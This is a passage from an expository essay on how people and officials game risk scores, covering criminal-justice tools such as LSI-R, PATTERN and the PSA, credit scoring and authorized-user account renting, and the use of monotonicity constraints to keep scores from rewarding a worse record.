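Washington State looks like an exception. Georgiou (2018), in *The innovative bureaucrat*, found that officials there had applied the LSI-R in an unusual way that moved many people up to a higher level of supervision. He used the pattern of scores around the cut-offs to work out what the officials had changed, then built a version of the score without those changes. The altered score predicted serious reoffending better than the version without them, especially among high-risk people. Georgiou concludes that the officials had good reason for the changes.

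The institute's earlier study gives some idea of how scores were distributed before they had consequences. They formed a smooth bell curve that peaked at 20, and reoffending rose steadily as scores increased, with no natural cut-off. Washington State's cut-offs were therefore drawn for convenience, and an official who pushed someone over one was moving them across a line between people whose risk hardly differed.

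Officials improved the prediction in Washington but worsened it in the federal system, perhaps because a blanket rule dominates the federal figures, whereas Washington's officials apparently picked out individuals. Washington's officials may also have known things that the LSI-R missed. The institute found that a few extra measures that the state already had could make the tool much more accurate. Officials who took such facts into account would have predicted better than the score alone, though their advantage would have been smaller if the score had been more accurate. Georgiou's dissertation, *Essays on the Economics of Criminal Justice Administration*, found no conclusive evidence that officials moved some groups up more than others.

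Overrides are also hard to judge because a higher supervision level changes what happens to the person. In federal probation, low-risk people whom officers moved to the highest level got nearly as many contacts as high-risk people. Among all low-risk people with an override, 55% received treatment paid for by the probation office, compared with 10% of other low-risk people. If the extra contacts and treatment prevented crimes, the officers could have been right about the risk despite the low rearrest rate.

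Studies conflict on whether closer supervision reduces reoffending. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined parole officers who could depart from the recommended level of supervision near a cut-off. Because parolees were assigned to officers at random, the study could separate the effect of an officer's decision from the characteristics of the parolee. Moving people to a higher level of supervision consistently reduced reoffending. But Georgiou found that people in Washington who received more supervision did not reoffend less than similar people who received less. In the federal data, supervision would have had to cancel out the extra risk almost exactly to produce rates of 4.2% against 4.0% at the low level and 10.8% against 10.9% at the low/moderate level. That is possible but would be quite a coincidence, and the simpler explanation is that most of these people were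 never high-risk.

### How an altered score misleads the next validation

Agencies validate a risk tool by comparing old scores with what people went on to do, and they may then change its weights. Altered scores distort both steps and can bias the results in either direction.

Suppose a risk score includes an item on employment, and 20% of people with a job are rearrested, compared with 40% of those without one. The item's true predictive value is this gap of 20 percentage points.

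Now suppose that 200 of the people without a job falsely claim to have one, and that they are as likely to be rearrested as the 200 who admit to being jobless. The records show 800 people with a job, of whom 120 + 80 = 200 were rearrested, or 25%. The 200 recorded as jobless still have a rate of 40%, so the gap has shrunk to 15 points. An agency that trusts its records will conclude that having a job predicts rearrest less strongly than it does and cut the item's weight. People who really have jobs then get less credit for them.

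The records would look exactly the same whoever made the false entries, even if an officer with no special insight into people's risk ticked the box for 200 of them to get them under a cut-off.

But the officer may be good at judging who is low-risk. Suppose he records the 200 jobless people he trusts as employed, and only 20% of them are rearrested. The other 200 jobless people must then have a rate of 60%. The records now show 20% for people with a job and 60% for people without, a gap of 40 points. This is twice the true gap, because the recorded answers also reflect the officer's judgment. An agency that gives the item more weight on this evidence will overstate the risk of every jobless person whose officer fills in the form honestly. Something like this may have happened in Washington, where the altered score performed better than the unaltered one. A state that adopted the LSI-R because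 of Washington's altered results would get the questions but not the officials whose judgment may have improved those results.

| How the records were made | Rearrested, "has a job" | Rearrested, "no job" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 200 false entries, made without regard to risk | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| 200 false entries, for people the officer rightly trusts | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

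A person's risk class can distort the results even if every input is true. Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration in Virginia reduced new felony convictions for up to seven years after sentencing. If a high score sends more people to prison, they have less opportunity to reoffend, and their scores will seem too high. Gaming adds to the distortion, because a high-risk person who gets into the low class with a false answer stays free and has more time to be rearrested, which raises that class's rearrest rate.

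One remedy is to validate a tool on scores from before anyone had a reason to change them, as Washington's institute did with the LSI-R and the National Institute of Justice did with PATTERN. The weights then reflect how the items relate to reoffending when nobody is gaming the tool. But the agency will apply those weights to people who may be gaming it, and if gaming only adds noise, the tool will be no more accurate for them than it was in validation.

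A second remedy is to keep the original entries alongside the changed ones. Cohen and his co-authors could show that federal overrides made predictions worse because the system stored both the original and the overridden risk levels. Georgiou had to reconstruct Washington's original scores statistically. If a pretrial officer tries out different answers about jobs and drugs and keeps the one he likes, the original answers may be impossible to recover.

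## Evidence from credit scoring

Credit bureaus keep better records than courts do. A researcher with access to American credit files can look up a person's score in any quarter, the accounts that produced it and the debts the person later failed to pay. (The direction changes here, because borrowers want a higher score.)

The cut-offs are also easier to find. Scores usually run from 300 to 850. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, adopted credit scores in 1995. Under their best-known guideline, lenders should refuse anyone below 620. A lender can set the guideline aside and examine an application by hand, but that takes about two working days instead of 60 to 90 minutes, and the small profit on a mortgage rarely covers the extra work.

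Outcomes are also easier to observe in credit than in criminal justice. A court that jails a defendant never learns whether he would have reoffended if released. A lender that rejects an applicant can still see in the credit file how the applicant repays other debts, such as a car loan or credit cards, though not how the rejected loan would have gone.

Gaming is unlikely to produce a cluster of borrowers just above 620. *Credit and Voting* (2024) describes scores as spread continuously across the population, although banks raise total credit in jumps at certain scores. Banks set these thresholds locally, so borrowers have no single score to aim for. Following the same people over time gives better evidence of gaming.

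### Homebuyers who had just moved up

*Credit Score Doctors* (Hu, Huang and Simonov, 2020) uses a random 5% sample of Americans with credit files. (Luojia Hu, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is not the Hu who proved that subsidies can backfire.) The study covers 170,624 people who bought a first home between 2000 and 2012. It excludes buyers whose score was below 450 in the year before the purchase, because they had little hope of crossing a score threshold, and those whose score was above 740, because they had little to gain from crossing one.

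The buyers fell into three main bands: subprime (550 to 619), near-prime (620 to 679) and prime (680 to 739). Average mortgage rates were 6.37% for subprime buyers, 6.01% for near-prime and 5.80% for prime. About 29% of the buyers were in a higher band when they bought than a year earlier.

Someone who had moved up a credit score band in the past year was about 2.2 percentage points more likely to buy a first home in a given quarter than someone with the same score who had not. A rise within a band made no difference. Among people who had moved up a band, the chance of buying grew by about 4 percentage points for every 100 points of score gained, and those with small gains were hardly more likely to buy than anyone else.

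That last result does not fit the standard model, in which people make the easiest change that works. A borrower at 610 who only wanted the better band would stop at 620. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern suggests borrowers were not steering their scores precisely to the cutoff. Borrowers probably cannot do so, because they do not know how many points a given change will bring. The data also use Equifax's own score, whereas lenders mostly use FICO scores, so a 620 in the data only roughly matches a lender's 620.

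The table shows the main finding, the share of buyers who later fell at least 90 days behind on any debt, including their mortgage, credit cards and car loans.

| Band at purchase | Within one year: had stayed in band | Within one year: had moved up | Within four years: had stayed in band | Within four years: had moved up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 24.4% | 32.6% | 48.7% | 58.0% |
| Near-prime | 7.7% | 10.7% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
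| Prime | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

In every score band, buyers who had recently moved up into it did worse than those who had been there all along, although lenders probably gave both groups the same terms. Nearly all of the gap opened in the first year among subprime buyers, but less than a fifth of it did among prime buyers. The gap existed before and during the housing boom, and after the crash, when lenders had become much stricter.

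Some of the gap isn't due to gaming. People who have just moved up into a new score band tend to be near the bottom of it, and a person at 625 is riskier than one at 675 however they got there. When Hu and colleagues compared buyers with exactly the same score, the gap after two years was about 2 percentage points, down from between 3.0 and 8.6 depending on the band. The larger figures still matter to a lender that charges everyone in a band the same rate.

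Within two years, 19.9% of buyers who had moved up to near-prime were delinquent, compared with 36.3% of those who had stayed subprime and 14.6% of those who had been near-prime all along. Their rate was about three quarters of the way from the subprime rate to the near-prime rate, so by this measure about three quarters of their apparent improvement was real. The measure is crude, since people who moved up were probably near the top of the subprime band to begin with. But it suggests that the two explanations Hu and colleagues contrast, the "good citizen" whose credit really improved and the "cosmetic surgery" patient whose score only looks better, can both be partly right.

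Hu and colleagues estimate that the buyers who moved up cost the other borrowers in their band as much as 0.24 to 0.38 percentage points of interest a year, or $7,100 to $11,200 over the life of a $100,000 mortgage. That looks high, because the mortgages of buyers who moved up were only 0.5 to 0.9 points more likely to become delinquent within two years than those of other borrowers with the same scores. Even if 29% of buyers had moved up and the lender lost half of every delinquent loan, the extra loss would be at most 0.13% of the money lent, or less than 0.07 points a year. The true cost is probably higher than that, because the delinquency gap is wider within a band than at equal scores, but the estimate by Hu and colleagues is best read as an upper limit.

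### Lucky timing and scores that drift back

Scores also change for non-strategic reasons. For example, a borrower pays off a card with a tax refund, and the score jumps and then falls back over the next few months. If people buy homes when their scores happen to be high, those scores will overstate their creditworthiness even though nobody tried to raise them.

Buyers' credit scores rose before the purchase, peaked one quarter after it and then fell, while the scores of similar people who did not buy stayed much flatter. The fall came mainly from buyers who had moved up a score band, and their scores ended up lower than before the purchase.

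To separate this drift from strategy, Hu and colleagues looked at how far each score had risen. If drift were the only cause, a rise of a given size should predict the same delinquency whether or not it crossed a threshold. A rise of 100 points went with a delinquency rate about 0.9 percentage points higher among buyers who had not crossed one, and 4 to 5 percentage points higher among those who had. Hu and colleagues conclude that drift cannot explain the difference.

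The test is weaker than it looks because almost all the large gains belong to people who crossed a line. Each band is 60 points wide, so anyone who gained 60 points or more and ended up in one must have crossed a line. If larger gains tend to reverse by a larger fraction, the data would show the same pattern without any strategy.

House prices provide another test. Buyers have more reason to raise their scores in a city where prices are rising fast, because buying quickly matters more and a better score saves more interest, whereas random drift should be the same everywhere. In the quarter of cities where prices had risen least, buyers who had moved up were 1.05 points more likely than others to be delinquent within two years. In the quarter where prices had risen most, the difference was about 1.9 points.

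Buyers in those fast-rising cities also went about it differently:

| What buyers did before the purchase | Slowest price growth | Fastest price growth |
|---|---|---|
| Paid off a loan and took out a new one | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Paid off a loan without taking out a new one | 13.0% | 6.8% |
| Cut heavy card use without raising the limit | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Cut heavy card use in other ways, such as a higher limit | 17.7% | 24.0% |

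Hu and colleagues class the first and last rows as cosmetic and the middle two as prudent. A person who owes $3,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit is using 75% of it. Either paying off $1,000 or getting the limit raised to $6,000 would lower that to 50%, but only the payment reduces the debt.

This is the study's best evidence for gaming, but it has several weaknesses. The difference between 1.05 and 1.9 is only marginally significant. Cities where prices grew fastest may also have had the worst crashes. Those crashes would have hurt financially stretched buyers most, and buyers who had only just qualified were more likely to be stretched. Each of the four behaviors made a buyer's score only 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to rise, so they can explain only a few of the crossings.

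Lenders, rather than borrowers, may also have caused some of the "cosmetic" changes. Kovrijnykh, Livshits and Zetlin-Jones (2026), in *Building Credit Histories*, found that when someone opens another credit card, their existing lenders typically raise their limits too, especially if the person is new to credit. They interpret this as lenders treating a rival's willingness to lend as good news about the borrower. A borrower can therefore end up using a smaller share of their credit without asking for a higher limit. Someone who knows this could also open a card just to get their existing limits raised.

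Hu and colleagues leave open whether buyers raised their scores or waited for a chance rise and then applied. They lean toward the first explanation because, for most of the period, few people could track their scores from month to month. No bank offered its cardholders a FICO monitoring service until Washington Mutual did in 2007. Both behaviors cost a lender the same, but only raising the score is gaming in the strict sense, since a borrower who waits has done nothing to change it.

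One of the three researchers had raised his own credit score by more than 140 points, to 745. He was new to the United States and had almost no credit history, and on his real estate agent's advice he took out three one-month loans of $5,000, with an old car as collateral.

### Borrowing someone else's history

People can also raise a score by adding someone else's good record to their own. A cardholder can name an authorized user, who may spend on the card but does not have to pay the bill. The card's limit and payment history then appear on the authorized user's credit report, according to the credit bureau Experian's *Will Being an Authorized User Help My Credit?*. Parents do this for their children, and Fortune (2023) quotes a TikTok video that promises a score of 800 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

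Credit scores count authorized-user accounts because of a rule against discrimination. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) traces the rule to women who could not get credit in the 1970s because lenders reported joint accounts in the husband's name alone. Since 1975, the Federal Reserve's Regulation B has required lenders to report accounts on which a spouse is an authorized user, and to consider them when that spouse applies for credit. Lenders generally report all authorized users without noting which ones are spouses, so a scoring company that wants to count spouses has to count everyone.

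By 2007, companies were selling authorized-user places on strangers' credit cards. The card's history appeared on the buyer's credit report, but the buyer received neither the card nor its account number. The Los Angeles Times' *Doling out cash for better credit* reports that one company, Instantcreditbuilders.com, charged $900 for the first card and paid the cardholder $100 to $150 for each place. A retired army officer in California was making more than $2,500 a month from 19 places on two old cards. Alipio Estruch, a Florida real estate agent, paid $1,800 for places on three cards in December. By January his score had risen from 550 to 715, and in March he bought a $449,000 house with no down payment.

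These prices give a rare direct measure of manipulation cost. The company claimed that one card added 30 to 45 points, which works out at $20 to $30 a point. After adjusting for down payment size, Hu and colleagues estimated that subprime buyers paid about 0.25 percentage points more interest than near-prime buyers, or $750 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. A rented card would therefore pay for itself in a little over a year. On the company's figures, the gaming range below 620 was at least 30 to 45 points wide for anyone who planned to keep the mortgage for two years, and wider for people who could not get a loan without crossing that threshold.

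However, the company had a reason to exaggerate. Estruch also blamed his low score partly on identity theft, and if he was right, the rented cards may have moved his score closer to his real risk.

Avery and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale. They used about 300,000 credit files from 2003 to build their own credit score, which ranks people from 0 to 100, so a score of 25 means that a quarter of people score that low or lower. They then added to each file an imaginary authorized-user account that was sixteen years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments.

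The average score rose by 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained an average of 22.4 points, from 37.9. The average score of people with one or two accounts rose from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers moved up to prime.

Among subprime borrowers who had been delinquent at least twice in the past two years, only 7.9% moved up. Borrowing another person's credit history mostly helps people who have little of their own, because their files contain little else to offset it.

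In late 2008 the Federal Trade Commission and 24 state agencies took action against 33 credit repair companies, one of which, RCA Credit Services, fought the case. Duque-Ribeiro reports in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* that RCA had promised that rented accounts would lift FICO scores into the 700s. Simulations by Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, showed that this rarely worked within a short time for people with low scores, so buyers like Estruch may have been exceptions. The court ruled against RCA.

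### How FICO responded

Fair Isaac said in June 2007 that it would change its formula to close the loophole. It first planned to ignore authorized-user accounts, as the competing VantageScore did. That would have stopped the renting of accounts, but it would also have hurt spouses and children who had been using them honestly. Fair Isaac dropped the plan and kept the accounts in its next version, FICO 8, with less weight and a filter meant to screen out rented ones. Duque-Ribeiro does not explain how the filter distinguishes renters from relatives.

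Dropping the accounts would have reduced the score's accuracy only slightly. Avery and colleagues rebuilt their score without them and compared the two versions using the KS statistic. This is the largest gap, at any score, between the percentage of bad borrowers who fall below that score and the percentage of good borrowers who do. It was 57.1 percentage points with the accounts and 57.0 without them. Accuracy fell more for people with short or thin files, whose scores also dropped by 4 to 5 points on average without the accounts.

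Those files date from 2003, before the trade took off. The accounts held a little real information then, when few people were paying for them, perhaps because someone who shares a card with a reliable payer often has that person's financial support. The files cannot show how much information was left once strangers could buy a place on a card.

The practice of adding family members to a card as authorized users has since grown. Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who call it "nepo credit", analyzed 16 years of credit data (reported in Money, 2026). They found that about 16% of 21-year-olds are authorized users, nearly twice the share in 2010. These users' scores start about 30 points higher than those of others their age, with a boost of 22 to 42 points depending on how long they have been on the card. They were also 2.7 percentage points more likely to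 get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage.

They were also 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind than people who had started with the same score on their own record. For those with the longest borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Their scores gradually fell over the following years, but many had already received the loan by then.

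Some of the 30 points therefore did not reflect a lower risk of default. Finding out how many would also require comparing the authorized users with people who started 30 points lower. If the borrowed history had no predictive value, the two groups would repay at the same rate. The 2003 files suggest that the authorized users would repay at a somewhat higher rate.

Bach, Campa and colleagues found in *Born to be Subprime* that inheriting a parent's credit history raised young people's first scores, and that those scores and their effects on who had a mortgage or a credit card were very persistent. This seems to conflict with the downward drift, but both findings can be true if the drift is small compared with the differences in where people start. A high first score may also reduce a borrower's risk of default, because it brings cheaper loans, which are easier to repay. An agency that checked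 the score against later defaults would then find it more accurate than it would have been without this effect.

### Buying or earning a better score

Credit-builder loans promise a better score by making the customer pay on time. The lender keeps the borrowed money in a locked account until the customer has made every monthly payment, so the customer is mainly buying a record of paying. Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2020), in *Credit building or credit crumbling?*, randomly encouraged some people to take out such a loan. On average this did not change their scores, and it made some of them fall behind on loans they already had, presumably because they could not afford even a modest extra payment. These loans seem a poor way to game a score, because only people who can spare the money every month benefit, and they are already better risks.

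Telling people that they could see their scores had a larger effect. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received messages saying that they could see their FICO score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments and their scores rose. This was improvement rather than gaming, because the score is supposed to predict late payments. The result also weakens Hu and colleagues' concern that easy monitoring will mostly help people doctor their scores, although the experiment did not single out people who were about to buy a house.

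Credit repair firms offer to raise a borrower's score by getting negative entries removed from the credit file. A borrower who disputes a mistake makes the score more accurate, like a defendant who corrects an old conviction record. But many of the firms in the 2008 crackdown claimed they could remove accurate entries. The crackdown concerned those claims, so it does not show how often accurate entries were actually removed.

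How much a borrower gains from these tactics depends on which score the lender uses. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares conventional scores with a machine-learning model and finds that the conventional scores misclassify many borrowers, which hurts young and low-income people most. Length of credit history accounts for 15% of the variation in conventional scores but only 8% of the variation in the model's rankings. Being added to an old card lengthens a person's credit history, so if the model's lower figure is accurate, conventional scores reward this form of gaming about twice as much as they should.

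A lender's choice of score therefore also determines what borrowers can game. FICO 8 counts a parent's card toward the score of a young applicant who relies on it, but the VantageScore that Avery and colleagues described did not. Mortgage lenders are also starting to consider rent payments and longer records of how borrowers use credit, according to Raynaud's *BNPL, Rent and Trended Data are Reshaping How Borrowers are Judged* (2026).

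### Loan officers and failing models

Borrowers rarely game their scores alone. The researcher with the old car got help from a real estate agent and a loan officer, who would both earn money if the purchase went through. Hu and colleagues heard similar stories about mortgage companies that ran "credit score clinics" during the boom, but had no data to test those stories.

Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower misreporting and loan performance*, studied outright misreporting by borrowers who overstated their assets to get just above a cut-off. Assets are easier to lie about than a credit score because the borrower reports them, whereas the score comes from the bureau.

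In *Loan officer incentives and the limits of hard information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied loan officers at a bank that let them use only hard information, meaning facts that fit into a form, such as income. Officers whose applicants fell short entered the data again, sometimes several times, until the loan cleared the cut-off.

Repeated attempts can get a loan past a cut-off even if every entry is defensible. Suppose an applicant has irregular income, which an officer could reasonably record in several ways, and each way has a 20% chance of getting the loan past the cut-off. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, with three attempts and 67% with five. In the bank's records, the applicant would look like a typical approved one. The pretrial officer in Virginia who retried answers for borderline defendants had the same advantage.

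Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found that models lenders had fitted to data from before the housing boom did not forecast defaults accurately during it, because incentives had changed and behavior had adapted. Figures from Hu and colleagues show how large such an error can be. Of the near-prime buyers who had stayed in their band, 20.8% became delinquent within four years if they bought between 2000 and 2003, and 31.2% if they bought between 2004 and 2007. A lender that relied on the earlier figure would have expected only about two thirds of the delinquencies that occurred in the later group.

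Score gaming by borrowers can explain only a small part of that increase. The delinquency rate rose by 10 points even among buyers who had not moved up. If the share of near-prime buyers who had just moved up had doubled from 20% to 40%, the band's delinquency rate would have risen by only about 2 points. Falling house prices and looser lending must have mattered much more. An agency that finds its risk score failing should therefore not assume that people are gaming it.

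### From borrowers to defendants

Whether these results apply in criminal justice depends on the score. A federal prisoner with a PATTERN score resembles a borrower much more than a defendant awaiting a bail decision does.

| | Borrower | Defendant at bail | Federal prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses when scoring happens | The borrower, by applying | The police, by making an arrest | The prison, every 90 or 180 days |
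| Cheap ways to gain a point | A higher card limit, a place on someone's card | With the PSA, none; with a questionnaire, a false answer | A short course, a place on the GED waiting list |
| What crossing the cut-off brings | A loan, or a rate 0.2 to 0.4 points lower | In Kentucky, a 6 to 13 point better chance of release without money bail | Up to a year off the time in prison |
| What researchers can observe afterwards | Missed payments on any debt | Rearrest, unless the defendant stays in jail | Rearrest after release |

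Borrowers can time their applications or buy a place on someone else's account with a good credit history, but defendants have no similar way to improve their scores. The credit studies are therefore of little use for judging whether defendants game the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). They are more relevant to the officials who fill in the forms, since loan officers and pretrial officers adjust the inputs in much the same way when a case falls just short of a cutoff. However, loan officers often earned commissions and pretrial officers did not, so the practice may be less common in courts.

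The simulated credit accounts helped people with little on file most and barely helped people with recent delinquencies. Completed prison courses also have uneven effects on PATTERN classes. They can move the 34-year-old woman with 42 points into the low-risk class, but they could not do so for Frank Delorenzo because his other points were too high. In both systems, the people who would gain most from a better class are least able to reach it by gaming, which limits the damage gaming does.

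Prisoners who reach the low-risk class also have to stay there for two assessments before they can use their credits. Similarly, Hu and colleagues recommend that mortgage borrowers should have had credit scores above 620 for a considerable time.

Researchers could repeat the homebuyer study with PATTERN. They would compare people who reached the low-risk category shortly before leaving prison with people who had the same final score but had been low-risk all along. If prisoners take courses merely for the points, the first group should be rearrested more often.

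The prison version would have an advantage, because it could measure the gap before people had a reason to game their scores. Hu and colleagues could not, since mortgage lenders were already using cut-offs when the credit data begin in 1999, and they had to argue about how much of the gap was drift. The National Institute of Justice has scores for people who left prison before PATTERN existed. Any gap in that group between recent arrivals and long-standing low scorers would come from drift and similar causes, and a wider gap among people released since 2020 would point to gaming.

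## Monotone rules

Buyers of rented credit accounts and prisoners who pick short courses are trying to look like better risks, but a badly built rule can reward people for a worse record. From here on, a lower score is again better for the person scored. To guard against rewarding a worse record, the score must not fall when the record gets worse, and the decision must not get harsher when the score falls. A rule that meets the second requirement is called a monotone rule.

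Either requirement can fail while the other holds. Suppose a defendant's score drops by two points after a third conviction. A court that detains everyone who scores 60 or more has a sensible cut-off, but it will release some people because they reoffended. Now suppose the score is sound, but the court releases everyone below 40 and everyone above 80. A person who gives up drugs and drops from 82 to 78 will be detained because of the improvement.

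Simple point systems usually meet both requirements. On Kentucky's old checklist, a worse answer added points, and more points never led to a better class. PATTERN puts a prisoner in the worse of two classes. This rule is also monotone, because lowering either score can't worsen the assigned class.

Neither requirement stops ordinary gaming. In the example with a cut-off of 60, the score and the decision are both monotone, yet everyone scoring from 60 to 65 still games the score to get below the cut-off. The requirements only ensure that nobody gains by making themselves look riskier.

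Monotone rules can also be flat in places, so that a worse record brings no added penalty. Under California's three-strikes law, for example, a minor felony could bring the same sentence as a robbery.

Under a related condition in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020), a rule is truthful if nobody can get a better decision by withholding facts. Kentucky's item on means of support meets this condition, since a defendant who offers no proof of support gains a point. PATTERN's drug item does not, because women score better if they keep drug use off their record. Every rule has a truthful equivalent, which gives each person the best decision they could have got by withholding. For PATTERN, that would mean subtracting 9 points from the scores of women who disclose drug use they could have hidden. They would have no reason to hide it, but the item would no longer distinguish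 them from women who never used drugs.

Monotone rules also help when people face several tests in a row. A defendant might play down a drug problem at a bail interview and then play it up to get into a treatment program. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) calls this zig-zagging and shows that people gain nothing from it if every test is monotone, under reasonable assumptions about how hard it is to change what the tests measure.

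### Late payments that lower the predicted risk

Even when each item in a score can only add points, a worse record can receive a lower score, because one act may change two items at once. On the PSA, a defendant who pleads guilty to a pending misdemeanor and avoids incarceration replaces the 3 points for a pending charge with 1 point for a misdemeanor conviction.

*How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) defines conditions that cover such swaps. Let f(s, m) be the predicted risk of a person with s serious and m minor events on record, with everything else held fixed.

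- Individual monotonicity: f never falls when s rises or when m rises.
- Weak pairwise monotonicity: for a person with equal counts, s = m, adding any number c of serious events raises f at least as much as adding c minor ones. In symbols, f(s, m + c) ≤ f(s + c, m).
- Strong pairwise monotonicity: the same inequality holds whatever the starting counts.

Chen and Ye apply the weak version to timing. A recent late payment should count at least as much as an old one, but only when the person has the same number of each, because the first late payment of either kind matters more than the fifth. They apply the strong version to severity, where an additional serious event should always count at least as much as an additional minor one.

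Their invented credit example shows why the strong version is needed. The model predicts the chance of default, so the borrower wants a low number. The lender counts payments that were 30 to 59 days late and payments that were at least 60 days late:

| Late payments on record | True chance of default | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| One of 30 days | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two of 30 days | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One of 60 days | 0.30 | 0.30 |
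| One of 30 days and one of 60 days | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Two of 60 days | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The fitted model adds a contribution for each kind of late payment, so a borrower with one of each gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The true figure is lower because a second late payment adds little information beyond the first. If the lender's past records contain nobody with one of each, the model fits those records perfectly.

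Suppose a borrower has one payment 60 days late on record and has just fallen 30 days behind on another. The model predicts a 0.5 chance of default. If the borrower waits another month, the second payment also becomes 60 days late and the prediction drops to 0.4. The borrower therefore benefits from waiting, and the lender may never notice, because borrowers who know the rule will avoid having one 30-day and one 60-day late payment on record. The model passes both of the other tests. More late payments never lower its prediction, and for a borrower with a clean record, a 60-day delay raises the prediction more than a 30-day one.

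The lender cannot fix this with small adjustments to the contributions. In a model that adds them up, the strong condition requires every extra 60-day late payment to count for at least as much as every extra 30-day one. The second 60-day late payment adds only 0.1, so the first 30-day one could add at most 0.1, when its true effect is 0.2. Chen and Ye prove that if the effect of the serious item ever flattens out completely, the minor item can have no effect. They therefore let the model treat the related items jointly. During training they add a penalty for breaking the conditions and raise it until the violations disappear.

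They also found the problem in a model trained on a public set of real credit records. A person had one payment 60 to 89 days late, one more than 90 days late and a third that had just passed 30 days. Waiting another month to make the third payment cut the predicted odds of default by about 40%. In the jointly trained model, waiting raised the odds slightly. Borrowers would need to know the model to exploit this, and they would pay late fees and interest in the meantime, but a borrower about to apply for a mortgage might still find it worthwhile.

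### Felonies and misdemeanors

Chen and Ye ran the same test on ProPublica's data from Broward County. They trained their own models to predict reoffending, so their results do not describe the COMPAS score itself. The table shows how much a person's past offenses add to the prediction, measured in log odds:

| Past offenses | No conditions | Weak condition | Strong condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One felony | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
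| Two felonies | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Three felonies | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| One felony and one misdemeanor | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

With no conditions, a second and a third felony each lower the predicted risk. The weak condition removes that error, but a person with a felony and a misdemeanor still has a higher predicted risk than a person with two felonies (0.50 versus 0.37). The difference raises the predicted odds of reoffending by about 14%, or roughly 3 percentage points for someone near an even chance. With the strong condition, two felonies count for slightly more than a felony and a misdemeanor (0.54 versus 0.53).

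The conditions cost almost nothing in accuracy. The AUC was between 0.717 and 0.719 for every version, including an unrestricted neural network.

If a risk score rated a person with two felonies as lower risk than one with a felony and a misdemeanor, the court would treat the first person better and could give no good reason for it. This is a stronger objection than Chen and Ye's warning that a person with one felony might choose to make the next crime a felony rather than a misdemeanor. That seems unlikely, because the law punishes felonies far more heavily and hardly anyone planning a crime knows how a model will count it.

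Even a published checklist can have this flaw. The PSA counts prior felonies once and prior misdemeanors once, however many there are. For a defendant who already has one felony conviction and a past sentence to incarceration, a second, nonviolent felony conviction adds nothing to the new-arrest score, but a first misdemeanor conviction adds 1 point. A weighted sum that counted every conviction would avoid this as long as a felony carried at least as many points as a misdemeanor.

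### Why fitted models break the order

Most of these errors come from small samples. Few people have four past felonies, so the average outcome for that group is noisy. If a fourth felony adds little real risk, a bit of noise is enough to make people with four felonies look safer than people with three.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, simulated how often noise hides a monotone relationship. They gave 10,000 simulated people a count of past events and a true outcome that always rose with the count, but by less with each event. They then added noise and checked whether the average outcome still rose from zero events to four. The averages were out of order about 2% of the time when the curve was fairly steep and 22% of the time when it was much flatter. The rate also rose from 3% to 30% as people with several events became rarer.

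A model trained on a larger data set can still penalize better grades. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a neural network on 19,064 law students to predict from college grades and an admission test score who would pass the bar exam. For students with a test score of 15, the network predicted a better chance of passing with a grade average of 2.7 than with one of 3.5. A simpler model that could never lower its prediction because of a better grade or test score was just as accurate, at 94.97% on new cases compared with 94.89% for the network.

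The constraint can reduce measured accuracy when the data show the opposite relationship, as they probably do for the COMPAS item on past drug treatment. A developer who requires that treatment never raise a score gives up some predictive power so that defendants have no reason to avoid treatment. Chen and Zhang similarly argue that a model should never weigh an old offense more heavily than a recent one, even if doing so would fit the data better, because people should have a chance to recover from past mistakes. Statistics alone therefore cannot settle which way each item should move the score.

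### The incentive to stay out of trouble

A defendant with a cheap way to lower the score has a reason to game it. Does a defendant also have a reason to obey the law? *Classification in Equilibrium* gives a simple formula. Let r be the stakes, meaning how much more the low-risk class is worth to a person than the high-risk class. Let p₁ be the chance of the low-risk class for someone who complies with the law, and p₀ the chance for someone who does not. Complying costs c, which might be the money a person could have made from theft. A person who complies can expect r × p₁ − c, and one who does not can expect r × p₀. Complying is therefore worthwhile when

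c ≤ r × (p₁ − p₀).

The right-hand side is the incentive to comply. If the low-risk class is worth 10 units, and 80% of compliers and 30% of offenders get it, the incentive is 5 units. Everyone who gives up less than 5 units by obeying the law will obey it.

Leniency alone does not change the incentive. If the court puts another 10% of each group in the low-risk class, the difference between the groups stays at 50 points. But if offenders learn to cross the cut-off and their chance of being classed as low-risk rises from 30% to 50%, the incentive falls to 3 units, and some people who used to obey the law no longer have enough reason to. If only the compliers learn to cross it, the incentive rises.

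A monotone rule never gives people an incentive to break the law, provided that a lower score is always better evidence of compliance, but its incentive to obey may be small. In Kentucky, falling below the cut-off raised the chance of release without money bail by at most 12.7 percentage points. Even if the score separated compliers from offenders perfectly, the incentive from the risk class would equal at most about an eighth of the value of release, and only for people who expected to face a bail hearing.

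### The rule that minimizes crime

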